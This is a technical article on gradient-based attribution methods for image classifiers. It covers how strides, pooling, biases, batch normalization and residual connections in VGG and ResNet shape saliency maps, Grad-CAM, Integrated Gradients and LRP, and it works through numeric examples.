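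*Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs* (Kinoshita and Kiya, 2020) describes when a strided convolution avoids the grid. The convolution's backward pass is a transposed convolution, which inserts zeros between the incoming gradient values and then applies the filter. At stride 2, a constant gradient stays constant if the filter is a 2×2 block of equal weights convolved with some other filter. In one dimension, the filter (1, 1, 1) turns a constant gradient of 1 into 1, 2, 1, 2, while (1, 2, 1) turns it into 2, 2, 2, 2, because (1, 2, 1) is (1, 1) convolved with itself. Average pooling meets this condition, but a learned filter would meet it only by chance.

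Kinoshita and Kiya propose putting a fixed averaging layer before each strided convolution. In a small network, this removed the checkerboard from the response to a constant gradient. It also raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 81.2% to 86.2% for ResNet-18 and from 85.2% to 86.3% for ResNet-101. They attribute the gain to the cleaner gradients, but the averaging layer also changes the forward pass, which could explain it just as well.

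### A 1×1 convolution with stride 2

The most uneven case is a 1×1 convolution with stride 2. Take a 4×4 feature map with one channel and a filter whose only weight is 2. The output has four values, which come from the first and third rows and columns. Suppose the gradient arriving at the output is

```
 1   2
-1   3
```

The gradient at the input is then

```
 2   0   4   0
 0   0   0   0
-2   0   6   0
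 0   0   0   0
```

Twelve of the sixteen positions get exactly zero, whatever the image and whatever the weight. If 2×2 average pooling did the downsampling and the 1×1 convolution followed at stride 1, the same total of 10 would reach all sixteen positions:

```
 0.5   0.5   1.0   1.0
 0.5   0.5   1.0   1.0
-0.5  -0.5   1.5   1.5
-0.5  -0.5   1.5   1.5
```

The zeros in the strided case are correct, because the layer discards those twelve values in the forward pass and changing them can't affect its output.

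| Layer | Gradient received by the input positions | Same pattern for every image? | Found in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2×2 average pool, stride 2 | a quarter each | yes, and even | DenseNet |
| 2×2 max pool, stride 2 | all of it at one position in four | no | VGG-16 |
| 3×3 max pool, stride 2 | one position per window, sometimes from several windows | no | ResNet-50, InceptionV1, DenseNet |
| 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | through 9, 12 or 16 weights | yes | ResNet-50, InceptionV1, DenseNet |
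| 3×3 convolution, stride 2 | through 1, 2 or 4 weights | yes | some versions of ResNet-50 |
| 2×2 convolution, stride 2 | through 1 weight each | yes | ConvNeXt |
| 1×1 convolution, stride 2 | only one position in four | yes | ResNet-50 |

### Where the stride sits in ResNet-50

In the first block of each of the last three stages of ResNet-50, the 1×1 convolution on the residual connection has a stride of 2, which halves the feature map's height and width. The layers that the connection bypasses must also halve them, and versions of ResNet-50 differ in how these layers do so.

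In the original version, the first 1×1 convolution of the bypassed layers has a stride of 2, so both routes through the block use the same quarter of the input positions. The first stage produces a feature map with 56×56 = 3,136 positions, but the second stage uses only 784 of them, so the gradient at the other 2,352 is exactly zero.

The version in torchvision, PyTorch's library of image models, moves the stride to the 3×3 convolution, a variant often called ResNet v1.5. Every position now receives some gradient through the bypassed layers, from one, two or four windows. The residual connection still adds gradient at only a quarter of the positions, the centres of the 3×3 windows, which each lie under just one window. The grid is therefore weaker than in the original version, but it doesn't disappear. Comparing the two versions' saliency maps would be a good test of the 1×1 stride's effect,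 since the networks are otherwise almost identical.

Residual connections also carry the grid back towards the pixels. In the original version, the last block before a downsampling step receives a gradient that is zero at three quarters of the positions. Its 3×3 convolution spreads some gradient to all positions, but only the remaining quarter also gets a direct contribution through the residual connection. The three downsampling steps create grids with spacings of 8, 16 and 32 image pixels, and the first convolution and the max-pooling layer add finer patterns with spacings of 2 and 4. The 7×7 filters of the first layer cover the whole image, so no pixel has a zero gradient merely because of its position.

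In *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) show the effect of these strides in an untrained ResNet-34. They used gradient descent to find an image that reproduces the network's activations. The image was noisier with the usual strides than with bilinear downsampling, which averages neighbouring values.

The same paper gives some evidence that networks with similar strides share these patterns. Plain gradient descent on the first stage of a ResNet-50 produced images whose activations in a second network, ResNet-34, closely matched those of the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.974. A method based on an image generator scored 0.954. With VGG-19, which downsamples by max pooling, as the second network, gradient descent scored 0.722 and the generator 0.801. The paper's explanation is that a second network with convolutional downsampling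 gives inflated similarity scores for images that gradient descent produced on a network of the same kind.

Some researchers remove or replace the layers that cause the noise. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), which studies medical images, reports that the max-pooling layer near the input of ResNet-18 gave "unusable noisy saliency maps". The researchers disabled that layer and replaced the 7×7 convolution at stride 2 with a 3×3 convolution at stride 1, but reported no measurements of the improvement.

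### Measuring the fine detail in a gradient

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) used a Fourier transform, which splits a map into waves of different frequencies, to measure the effect of downsampling. Smooth blobs consist mostly of low frequencies, while checkerboards and speckle have a lot of high ones. The researchers averaged the strength of each frequency over all directions and over 1,000 images, then fitted a straight line to the result. They call the slope of this line the power/frequency slope. A steeply negative slope means the map is smooth, and a slope near zero means fine detail is almost as strong as coarse structure.

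They followed the gradient backward through a ResNet50V2, the pre-activation version of ResNet-50. The slope jumped toward zero at each downsampling step and stayed fairly stable between steps. An untrained ResNet-50 showed much the same trend, so the jumps come from the architecture rather than from training. Replacing max pooling with average pooling made the slopes clearly steeper.

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that max pooling is a primary source of the high frequencies, but the ResNet experiment can't establish this. According to their appendix, they also replaced the strided convolutions in the average-pooling network, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

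The "max pooling" between the blocks also probably does not select a maximum. A standard ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, near the input. The names "ResNet50V2" and "MaxPooling2D" in the paper suggest that the network came from the Keras library. Keras's ResNet50V2 downsamples the residual connection with a max-pooling layer that has a 1×1 window and a stride of 2. The maximum of a single number is that number, so this layer keeps one position in four, like the 1×1 convolution in the example above. The paper does not state the window size, but if the network came from Keras, the jumps between blocks are due to this subsampling and to the strided 3×3 convolution beside it.

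VGG-16 provides a cleaner test, because max pooling does all of its downsampling. Muzellec and colleagues found that the gradient's high-frequency power rose sharply at each max-pooling layer, then fell somewhat in the convolutions. With average pooling, the gradient had less high-frequency power after each pooling layer than after the convolutions. The untrained network again resembled the trained one, with slightly more fine detail. This is good evidence that max pooling with windows larger than 1×1 adds high frequencies.

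They also varied the stride of the max-pooling layers in a trained VGG-16. A stride of 1 added less high-frequency detail than a stride of 2, while a stride of 4 added about as much as a stride of 2. This suggests that skipping positions adds high-frequency detail, as well as selecting a maximum. However, changing the stride of a trained network also changes the scale of the feature maps that reach its later layers to one that did not occur in training, so this result is less reliable than the one from the swap.

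### How much of the noise is due to strides?

*Smooth Deep Saliency* tests the effect of replacing strided convolutions in a trained network while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Herdt and colleagues built a "bilinear surrogate" by replacing every strided convolution except the network's first with two 3×3 convolutions at stride 1 and a bilinear downsampling step between them. They trained these replacements to reproduce the original layers' outputs and left the rest of the network unchanged.

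On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 surrogate had an accuracy of 76.05%, compared with 76.15% for the original. The ResNet-34 surrogate had an accuracy of 73.12%, compared with 73.29%. Noise was measured by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, after the maps were rescaled to a common magnitude. The total variation of the gradient fell by 8.2% for ResNet-50 and 11.1% for ResNet-34.

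They also tried changing only the backward pass. At each strided convolution, they averaged four copies of the gradient, shifted by zero or one position along each spatial axis. This lowered the total variation by 13.2% for ResNet-50 and 18.7% for ResNet-34. Part of that reduction probably comes from ordinary blurring, since averaging shifted copies would smooth any map.

These reductions are modest. Total variation counts useful detail, such as the edges of objects, as well as noise, but most of the roughness evidently remains after the strides are removed. The maps in this study also come from hidden layers, where the checkerboard is easiest to see. Herdt and colleagues describe the ResNet-34 map at the input as smooth even in the original network, so the grid at a hidden layer can fade before it reaches the pixels.

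Adversarial training also gives us reason to doubt that downsampling explains everything, because it makes gradients smoother without changing the architecture. Other likely sources of speckle are ReLUs switching on and off, as the work on shattered gradients suggests, and the particular weights a network learns.

### Noise from random initialization

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much a map changes when the same architecture is trained again on the same data. They trained 30 networks of each architecture, each with different random initial weights and a different order of training images. For each image, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the 30 maps at every pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the overall size of the mean divided by that of the standard deviation.

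| Map | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient, CIFAR-10 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Input gradient, Imagenette | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients, Imagenette | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM at the last stage, Imagenette | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. A ratio below 1 means the part of the map that varies between networks is larger than the part they share. At a ratio of 0.59, the gradients of two separately trained ResNet-18s would have a cosine similarity of about 0.26 on the same image. The ratio for Grad-CAM on ResNet-101 is 3.17, which would give a cosine similarity of about 0.91.

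The ResNet-18 networks all had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, so the differences between their maps are not due to some being much worse classifiers. In a separate comparison, giving every ResNet-18 the same initial weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so initialization alone doesn't explain most of the variation either. The random order of the training images was enough to produce quite different maps.

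Residual networks have no consistent advantage over VGG-19 in their input gradients. ResNet-18 does better on CIFAR-10 and ties on Imagenette, while ResNet-101 ties on CIFAR-10 and does worse on Imagenette. The Imagenette comparison is also confounded because Woerl and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in VGG-19 with softplus, a smooth approximation.

One experiment isolated individual design choices by training small networks on FashionMNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing. The networks had one to four convolutional layers with 4 to 128 filters, and each design was trained 20 times. The signal-to-noise ratio rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the network's width and fell with depth. Adding either ReLUs or max pooling reduced it sharply. Normalization made little difference. ResNet-18 had a ratio of 0.69 with batch normalization and 0.70 with instance normalization,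 which normalizes each image separately.

Max pooling makes a gradient rougher within one network and less reproducible between networks. This may be because the position of the maximum in each window depends on small details of the learned filters.

Averaging the maps of 30 networks improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. This should remove patterns that depend on the random weights, but not necessarily a grid caused by the strides, because all 30 networks have strides in the same places.

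### Does filtering make the maps more correct?

Muzellec and colleagues used their analysis to develop FORGrad, a method that removes high frequencies from the gradient before computing an attribution map. For each network and attribution method, they chose the cut-off frequency that maximized correctness on 1,280 images, then tested it on 1,280 others.

Their correctness score combines two tests. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important, and if the map is good, the class probability drops quickly. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, and the probability should rise quickly. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better.

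| Method | ResNet50V2 | ConvNeXt | Vision Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |

Filtering produced large gains on ResNet50V2. RISE, which masks random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, scored 0.41 and took 626 seconds per 100 images. Filtered SmoothGrad came close to that score in 48 seconds. But filtering made Integrated Gradients worse on ConvNeXt, which means that a cut-off chosen on one set of images can fail on another.

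Part of the gain could arise because the test gives maps higher scores simply for being smooth. Muzellec and colleagues checked this with random maps and found no such bias, with smooth random blobs scoring −0.02 and scattered random pixels 0.04. A different test, which blanks random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the output with their attribution scores, gave the scattered maps 0.31 and the smooth ones 0.14. On that test, filtering made almost no difference to the saliency maps of ResNet50V2 (0.40 before and 0.39 after).

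In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) report smaller gains from FORGrad on the same kind of insertion and deletion score. Saliency maps rose from 0.294 to 0.308 and Integrated Gradients from 0.374 to 0.407. They label these as results for ResNet-50, but the unfiltered scores match their averages over four networks. Their separate ResNet-50 results without filtering are 0.396 for saliency maps and 0.397 for Integrated Gradients. If the filtered scores are for ResNet-50 alone, filtering made the saliency maps considerably worse and helped Integrated Gradients only slightly. If they are also averages over the four networks, the gains are real but small. Until this is resolved, the evaluation neither confirms nor refutes the large gains reported in 2024.

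Møller and colleagues' scores for unfiltered saliency maps don't follow the amount of max pooling, although their paper also repeats the suggestion that pooling causes poor gradient-based maps in convolutional networks. VGG-16 has five max-pooling layers and scored 0.296, ResNet-50 has one and scored 0.396, and ConvNeXt has none and scored only 0.158. These networks differ in many other ways, so pooling could still have an effect, but max pooling is not the main thing that determines the score.

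### Is "artifact" the right word?

The input gradient is always mathematically correct for infinitely small changes to the input, even when it shows a grid or speckle. Many of these papers call those patterns artifacts, which wrongly suggests an error in the gradient.

The argument for "artifact" is that this fine detail tells us little about changes of a realistic size. Muzellec and colleagues tested it by moving a finite step ε away from an image x and comparing the actual output with the linear prediction

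f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x).

They then repeated the comparison with more and more strongly filtered gradients, which predicted the output nearly as well as the full gradient. Replacing the gradient with zeros, noise or a shuffled copy of itself gave much larger errors. On ConvNeXt and the vision Transformer, the errors for zeros and for the shuffled copy were about ten times those for the most heavily filtered gradient. They concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be treated as noise.

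The effect of filtering on the gradient's predictions depends on how the image changes. Suppose the gradient along a row of four pixels is (2, 0, 2, 0), and filtering makes it (1, 1, 1, 1). If all four pixels brighten by 0.1, both gradients predict that the score rises by 0.4. If only the first and third pixels brighten by 0.1, the original gradient still predicts 0.4, but the filtered one predicts 0.2. In general, filtering doesn't affect the prediction when the change to the image is smooth, but the filtered gradient's prediction can be badly wrong when the change follows the grid.

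The deletion test offers some evidence that the network really does use pixels unevenly. In a version of the FORGrad experiment that replaced removed pixels with random noise, filtering raised the insertion score of saliency maps from 0.27 to 0.37 but made the deletion score slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. The bilinear surrogate had a similar effect on the maps of DeepLift, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a baseline image. The surrogate's insertion scores were 2.1% better than the original network's, and its deletion scores were 11.8% worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that strided convolutions make some pixels count for more than others, so deleting just those pixels disrupts the original network more than a surrogate that uses its pixels more evenly.

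Whether to filter therefore depends on what the map is for. Fine detail mostly gets in the way when the goal is to find which part of an object a classifier relies on, since that means predicting the effect of covering or blurring whole regions. But the detail is correct and useful for predicting the effect of small changes that can differ from pixel to pixel, such as adversarial perturbations, and filtering discards it.

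## Why does one attribution method compute different things on VGG and ResNet?

Studies that compare attribution maps across architectures usually apply the same formula to every network. Some differences between the maps then come from how the formula interacts with the architecture, even though they look like differences in what the networks have learned. Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions, which loses no information in ResNet-50 but can badly distort the map of VGG-16. Input times gradient leaves out a network's additive constants, and batch normalization changes what those constants do. LRP needs a rule for the addition at the end of each residual block, and VGG-16 has no such addition.

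### Grad-CAM on a pooled head

Let A^f_ij be the value of channel f at position (i, j) of the last feature map, and let Z be the number of positions, which is 49 for a 7×7 map. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight equal to its average gradient,

α_f = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^f_ij,

and adds up the weighted channels:

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σ_f α_f · A^f).

The ReLU removes positions that count against the class. Class activation mapping (CAM) is an older method that only works on networks with a pooled head. It uses the class's weights w_f in the final linear layer directly:

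CAM = Σ_f w_f · A^f.

With a pooled head, the class score is

S = Σ_f w_f · (1/Z) · Σ_ij A^f_ij + b,

so the gradient ∂S/∂A^f_ij is w_f/Z at every position. Averaging 49 identical numbers changes nothing, so α_f is also w_f/Z, and Grad-CAM equals CAM apart from the factor 1/Z and the ReLU. The factor disappears when the map is rescaled for display. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, list ResNet, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and DenseNet among the architectures for which this holds. ConvNeXt is slightly different because it applies layer normalization between the pooling and the linear layer. Its gradient is still the same at every position, but the channel weights depend on the image.

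Before the ReLU, the values in ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map add up to S − b, the class score minus the bias, so the map shows exactly how much each of the 49 positions in the last feature map contributes to the score. This exactness doesn't carry over to the image, because each position depends on a large part of it. Stretching the 7×7 map over the photograph assumes that each position mostly reflects the patch underneath it.

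### Grad-CAM on a fully connected head

With a fully connected head, each position has its own weight, so the gradient varies across the feature map and averaging it loses information. Suppose the last feature map has a single 2×2 channel, and the head is one linear layer without a bias. The activations and the weights are

```
activations     weights
  1   0          3  -1
  0   2         -1  -1
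```

The score is 3·1 − 1·2 = 1. The gradient at each position equals the weight there, and the four weights, 3, −1, −1 and −1, average 0. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by this average, so the map is blank even though the top left position raised the score by 3.

With a blank map, the user can at least see that something is wrong. If the top left weight is 4 instead of 3, the score becomes 2 and the average gradient 0.25. The Grad-CAM map is then 0.25 in the top left and 0.5 in the bottom right, so it is brightest at the position that lowered the score by 2. Because averaging leaves only one number per channel, Grad-CAM can rescale a channel or reverse its sign but cannot change its pattern.

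HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

HiResCAM = Σ_f (∂S/∂A^f) ⊙ A^f,

where ⊙ means multiplication position by position. In the original example this gives

```
  3   0
  0  -2
```

The values add up to the score of 1, and the signs are correct. HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM on a network with a pooled head, such as ResNet-50, so it can replace Grad-CAM in a comparison without changing the ResNet-50 results.

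To measure the effect of averaging in trained networks, Draelos and Carin removed the pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 and ended each with one fully connected layer. They fine-tuned both on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with objects from 20 classes. The average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions of the positions ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across classes and networks. For HiResCAM the distance was zero by definition, because in such a network its map is the list of those contributions.

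Grad-CAM maps nevertheless overlapped slightly more with the object outlines. On the ResNet variant, the average overlap was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet variant, it was 29.4% for Grad-CAM and 28.9% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM highlights to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. People who choose a method by looking at its maps may therefore prefer the less accurate one.

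*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) introduced a test that reveals the same problem. Their *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extended it to deeper networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The test arranges four photographs in a 2×2 grid, passes each through the convolutional layers separately and connects each class score to only one photograph. The top left and bottom right photographs show the same class. Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could affect the score. The gradient at the other was zero, but Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid and applies that average everywhere, and the channels that detect the class were active in both photographs. Input times gradient, which does not average, attributed almost nothing to the disconnected photographs.

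This test also shows that Grad-CAM's accuracy on ResNet-152 comes from the pooled head. When a score depends on only part of the feature map, the averaging causes errors in a ResNet too.

HiResCAM only partly solves the problem for VGG-16. It is guaranteed to show each position's contribution only when the head is a single fully connected layer, but VGG-16's head has three, with ReLUs between them. The gradient at the last feature map therefore depends on which units in the head are active. The HiResCAM map still correctly shows the effect of very small changes at each position, but its values need not add up to the score, because the biases in the head also contribute to the score.

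The result also depends on which layer Grad-CAM uses. VGG-16 has a max-pooling layer between its last convolution and the head. If Grad-CAM uses the feature map before that pooling layer, the gradient is zero at three quarters of the positions in every channel.

### What happens to the biases?

Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients can disagree even in a network with one pixel and one unit. Let

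S = ReLU(2x − 1).

For the network ReLU(2x − 1), the score at x = 1 is 1 and the gradient is 2, so input times gradient gives 2. With a baseline of x = 0, the unit is off for the first half of the line from 0 to 1 and on for the second half, so the average gradient is 1 and Integrated Gradients gives 1, the same as the score. Without the bias, the network is ReLU(2x), which is on along the whole line, so both methods give 2, which is also the score.

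In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019), this becomes a general formula. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the image by a positive number k multiplies every hidden value by k and leaves the same units on, so S(kx) = k·S(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives

S(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂S/∂x_i.

The right-hand side is the sum of the input-times-gradient map. A network with biases behaves the same way if the image and all the biases are scaled together, which gives

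S(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂S/∂x_i + Σ_k b_k · ∂S/∂b_k.

For ReLU(2x − 1) at x = 1, the input term is 2 and the bias term is −1. Input times gradient distributes only the input term over the pixels.

The biases in the formula include batch normalization constants, so ResNet-50 has a bias term even if its convolutions have no bias parameters. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

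Smooth non-linearities add another kind of implicit bias. For example, at an input of 1, ConvNeXt's GELU returns about 0.84 and has a slope of about 1.08. Multiplying the input by the slope gives 1.08, so the linear approximation needs a constant of −0.24 to match the output. In ConvNeXt, input times gradient therefore leaves out a constant at every GELU as well as the usual biases.

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no attribution map can both stay the same as long as no ReLU switches and determine the score when combined with the image. Both properties seem desirable, but they conflict even for a linear function of two pixels, which has three parameters (two weights and a bias), while the map has only two numbers. The input gradient has the first property and Integrated Gradients has the second.

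Their alternative, FullGrad, adds maps of the bias terms to the input-times-gradient map. A convolution applies its bias at every position, so each channel's bias term forms a two-dimensional map that can be enlarged to the size of the image. FullGrad takes the absolute value of each map, rescales it to between 0 and 1, enlarges it and sums the results.

Because of the absolute values and the rescaling, the final map no longer adds up to the score, even though the underlying formula is exact. They also make the result depend on the number of channels. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels across its convolutional layers, while ResNet-50 has 26,560, each with its own implicit bias from batch normalization. If every channel contributes a map with the same range, the bias terms outnumber the single input term by far more in ResNet-50.

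### Networks without biases

Another solution is to build the network without biases. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that input times gradient then equals Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. Without biases, S(αx) = α·S(x) for any positive α, so the gradient is the same at αx as at x. Integrated Gradients then averages identical gradients along the line from zero to x, so it can be computed with a single backward pass.

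The proof requires that multiplying any layer's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. Convolutions without biases, ReLU, max pooling, average pooling and residual additions all meet this requirement, but standard batch normalization does not, because it adds constants. Removing the bias parameters from ResNet-50's convolutions would therefore not be enough for the proof to apply. Hesse and colleagues report that removing the biases from a network reduces its accuracy surprisingly little.

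Halving all the input values of a network without biases halves all its class scores, so the predicted class cannot change. An input of zeros gives every class a score of zero. The two attribution methods are also equal only for a baseline of zero, which is not necessarily a black image. For many networks, preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training images from each pixel, so zero means the average colour.

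Which pixel value is encoded as zero also affects how input times gradient divides a score between the image and the biases. In the one-pixel example, suppose the network receives x′ = x − 0.5 instead of x. The same function is now ReLU(2x′), which has no bias. The image x = 1 becomes x′ = 0.5, and input times gradient gives 1 instead of 2, even though the gradient and the score are the same and only the number that represents a black pixel has changed.

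### How much of the score comes from biases?

In *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the bias term in several ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they fixed which ReLUs were on and which inputs max pooling selected. The network then becomes a linear function plus a constant, which is the total contribution of the biases. They averaged this constant's share of the score over 100 validation images.

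| Network | Share of the score from biases |
| --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 78.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.1% |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 84.3% |
| VGG-19 | 85.5% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 85.8% |
| Inception v3 | 91.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 95.0% |

In all seven networks, the sum of the input-times-gradient map accounts for less than a quarter of the score on average, so it is a poor estimate of the score in both VGG and ResNet. The image also influences the rest of the score, because it determines which units are on and therefore which biases take effect.

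The main text of the study says that the share of the biases grows with an architecture's performance on benchmarks. The table does not support this as a general rule, since ResNet-152 is more accurate than VGG-19 but its biases have a smaller share. The appendix limits the claim to the VGG and SqueezeNet families. The shares also vary considerably from image to image, with a standard deviation of 13.6 percentage points for VGG-19 with batch normalization. They would also change if the zero point of the input moved.

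Batch normalization has almost no effect on the total share in VGG-19, but it changes which layers contribute. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues found two peaks in the contribution without batch normalization, one in the first layers and one just before the fully connected layers. In the VGG networks with batch normalization, most of the contribution came from these later layers.

### Why smoothing works on VGG-19 but not on ResNet-152

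Rao and colleagues found a difference between VGG and ResNet that seems to come from batch normalization. They took photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence and arranged them in grids of four, each from a different class. This time the network processed the whole grid at once. For each class, they computed the fraction of the map's positive attribution that fell on that class's photograph. An evenly spread map scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1.

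At the input, the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients all did poorly on VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Positive attribution was almost as likely to fall on the wrong photographs as on the right one. When the researchers applied input times gradient and Integrated Gradients to the last feature map instead, both located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over these methods therefore comes from explaining only the last few layers. (At that layer, input times gradient is the same calculation as HiResCAM.)

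They then blurred the maps at the input. On VGG-19, blurring greatly improved both input times gradient and Integrated Gradients. With a very wide blur, Integrated Gradients at the input did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. On the ResNets, blurring improved Integrated Gradients but not input times gradient.

The rank correlation with Grad-CAM shows the same pattern. It measures whether a method does well on the same grids as Grad-CAM at the last layer. The table gives the highest correlation across six blur widths.

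| Map at the input | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, blurred | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Input times gradient | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Input times gradient, blurred | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Rao and colleagues say blurring fails because of batch normalization. Blurring adds up the attributions of neighbouring pixels, so it helps when their sum reflects how that part of the image affects the score. Batch normalization centres the values in each channel around zero. The researchers say this effectively randomizes the signs of the contributions, while the layer's constants determine whether they count for or against the class.

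For example, a convolution might output −3 in a channel whose average is −5. Subtracting the average gives 2, so the unit is on. If the later layers give this unit a positive weight, the unusually high value of −3 is evidence for the class. The linear decomposition splits the 2 into −3 from the image and +5 from a constant. Input times gradient keeps the −3 and drops the +5, so the evidence appears with the wrong sign, and adding up neighbouring pixels does not correct this.

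To test their explanation, Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on a VGG-19 with batch normalization. As on ResNet-152, blurring did not systematically improve input times gradient. This is much better evidence than comparing VGG-19 with ResNet-152, because the two VGG-19s have the same kind of head and neither has residual connections. Batch normalization alone is evidently enough to produce the effect.

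The experiment doesn't show that random signs are the reason. The total size of the bias term is probably not the reason, since Navarrete Michelini and colleagues measured it at 85.5% for VGG-19 and 85.8% for the version with batch normalization. The layers in which the biases act, or the signs of their contributions, may matter more. Blurring still helps Integrated Gradients on ResNets. This fits an explanation based on the biases, because Integrated Gradients spreads the whole change in the score over the pixels, including the part that comes from the biases.

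### How LRP divides a residual addition

In LRP, a unit's relevance R is its share of the class score. If the unit's inputs contribute z₁, z₂ and so on to its value, the basic rule gives input j the amount

R_j = R · z_j / Σ_i z_i.

In a plain ReLU network, this rule gives the same result as input times gradient, as Hesse and colleagues note. Most users of LRP modify the rule. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it from getting too close to zero. The γ-rule gives positive contributions more weight, and the z⁺-rule uses only the positive ones.

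At the addition in a residual block, LRP must divide the relevance between the block's input x and the output F of its layers. Suppose that for one unit x = 3 and F = −2, so their sum is 1, and that the unit's relevance is also 1. The rules divide this relevance as follows.

| Rule at the addition | Relevance of x = 3 | Relevance of F = −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 3 | −2 |
| γ-rule with γ = 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 |
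| Positive contributions only | 1 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The total is 1 in every row, but the rules disagree on whether F counts for or against the class. Applying LRP to a network without residual connections doesn't require choosing among these rules, so "LRP on VGG-16" specifies the computation more fully than "LRP on ResNet-50".

The proportional rule produces very large shares when the two branches nearly cancel. If F were −2.9, the sum would be 0.1, and a relevance of 1 would split into 30 and −29. These large shares are harmless when LRP uses the basic rule throughout, because the relevance reaching the unit is then its value times its gradient, so it is small too. But if the later layers use a different rule, the relevance can be large even though the value is small. Using only positive contributions avoids the large numbers, but it ignores a block that reduces a unit's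 value, even if that reduction is how the network rules out a competing class.

Equal sharing ignores the size of the branches. It also gives all paths through the network the same weight, so the average path in ResNet-50 would run through the layers of 8 of the 16 blocks. But Veit and colleagues found that short paths dominate the gradient. The layers of a trained residual block usually add only a small correction to x, so half of the relevance seems too much for them.

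LRP software offers more than one of these options. *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet*, a tutorial for the LRP library Zennit, uses a preparation step for ResNet-18 so that each branch receives relevance according to its contribution. It also demonstrates a version without this step, which treats the two branches equally. The tutorial does not measure which version's maps are more correct.

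Rao and colleagues tested how much LRP's rules matter by varying γ in the convolutional layers of VGG-19 and ResNet-152. LRP at the input located the correct photograph poorly when γ was 0.01 or below. With larger values, or with positive contributions only, LRP located the photograph well in both networks and did better than the other methods.

They doubt that the good results mean the maps reflect everything the network computes. If LRP passes on only positive contributions, the attributions keep the signs they had at the last layer, where most methods work well. The map at the input then depends largely on that layer and omits negative contributions from the layers in between. A method can therefore score well on this test while ignoring part of the network.

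### Merging batch normalization into convolutions

LRP also needs a way to handle batch normalization. The usual one is to merge each batch normalization layer with the convolution before it, a step known as canonization. Let s = γ/√(σ² + ε) be the fixed scale of the batch normalization layer, where γ is its learned scale, not the parameter of the LRP rule. A convolution with weights w and bias b can do the work of both layers if its weights and bias become

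w′ = s · w
b′ = s · (b − μ) + β.

The network computes the same function with one fewer layer. Zennit's tutorial describes this step as necessary for LRP to work properly on a VGG with batch normalization.

A small example shows why. Let two inputs, both equal to 1, enter a convolution with weights 2 and −1, so its output is 1. Batch normalization multiplies this by −1 and adds 3, and the result is 2. Merged, the two layers compute

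−2x₁ + x₂ + 3.

The input x₁ lowers the result and x₂ raises it. Suppose the unit has a relevance of 2, and LRP uses only positive contributions and ignores the constant. In the merged layer, LRP assigns all the relevance to x₂. If LRP instead passes the relevance unchanged through batch normalization to the convolution, whose weights are 2 and −1, all the relevance goes to x₁. Without the merge, LRP therefore assigns the relevance to the wrong input.

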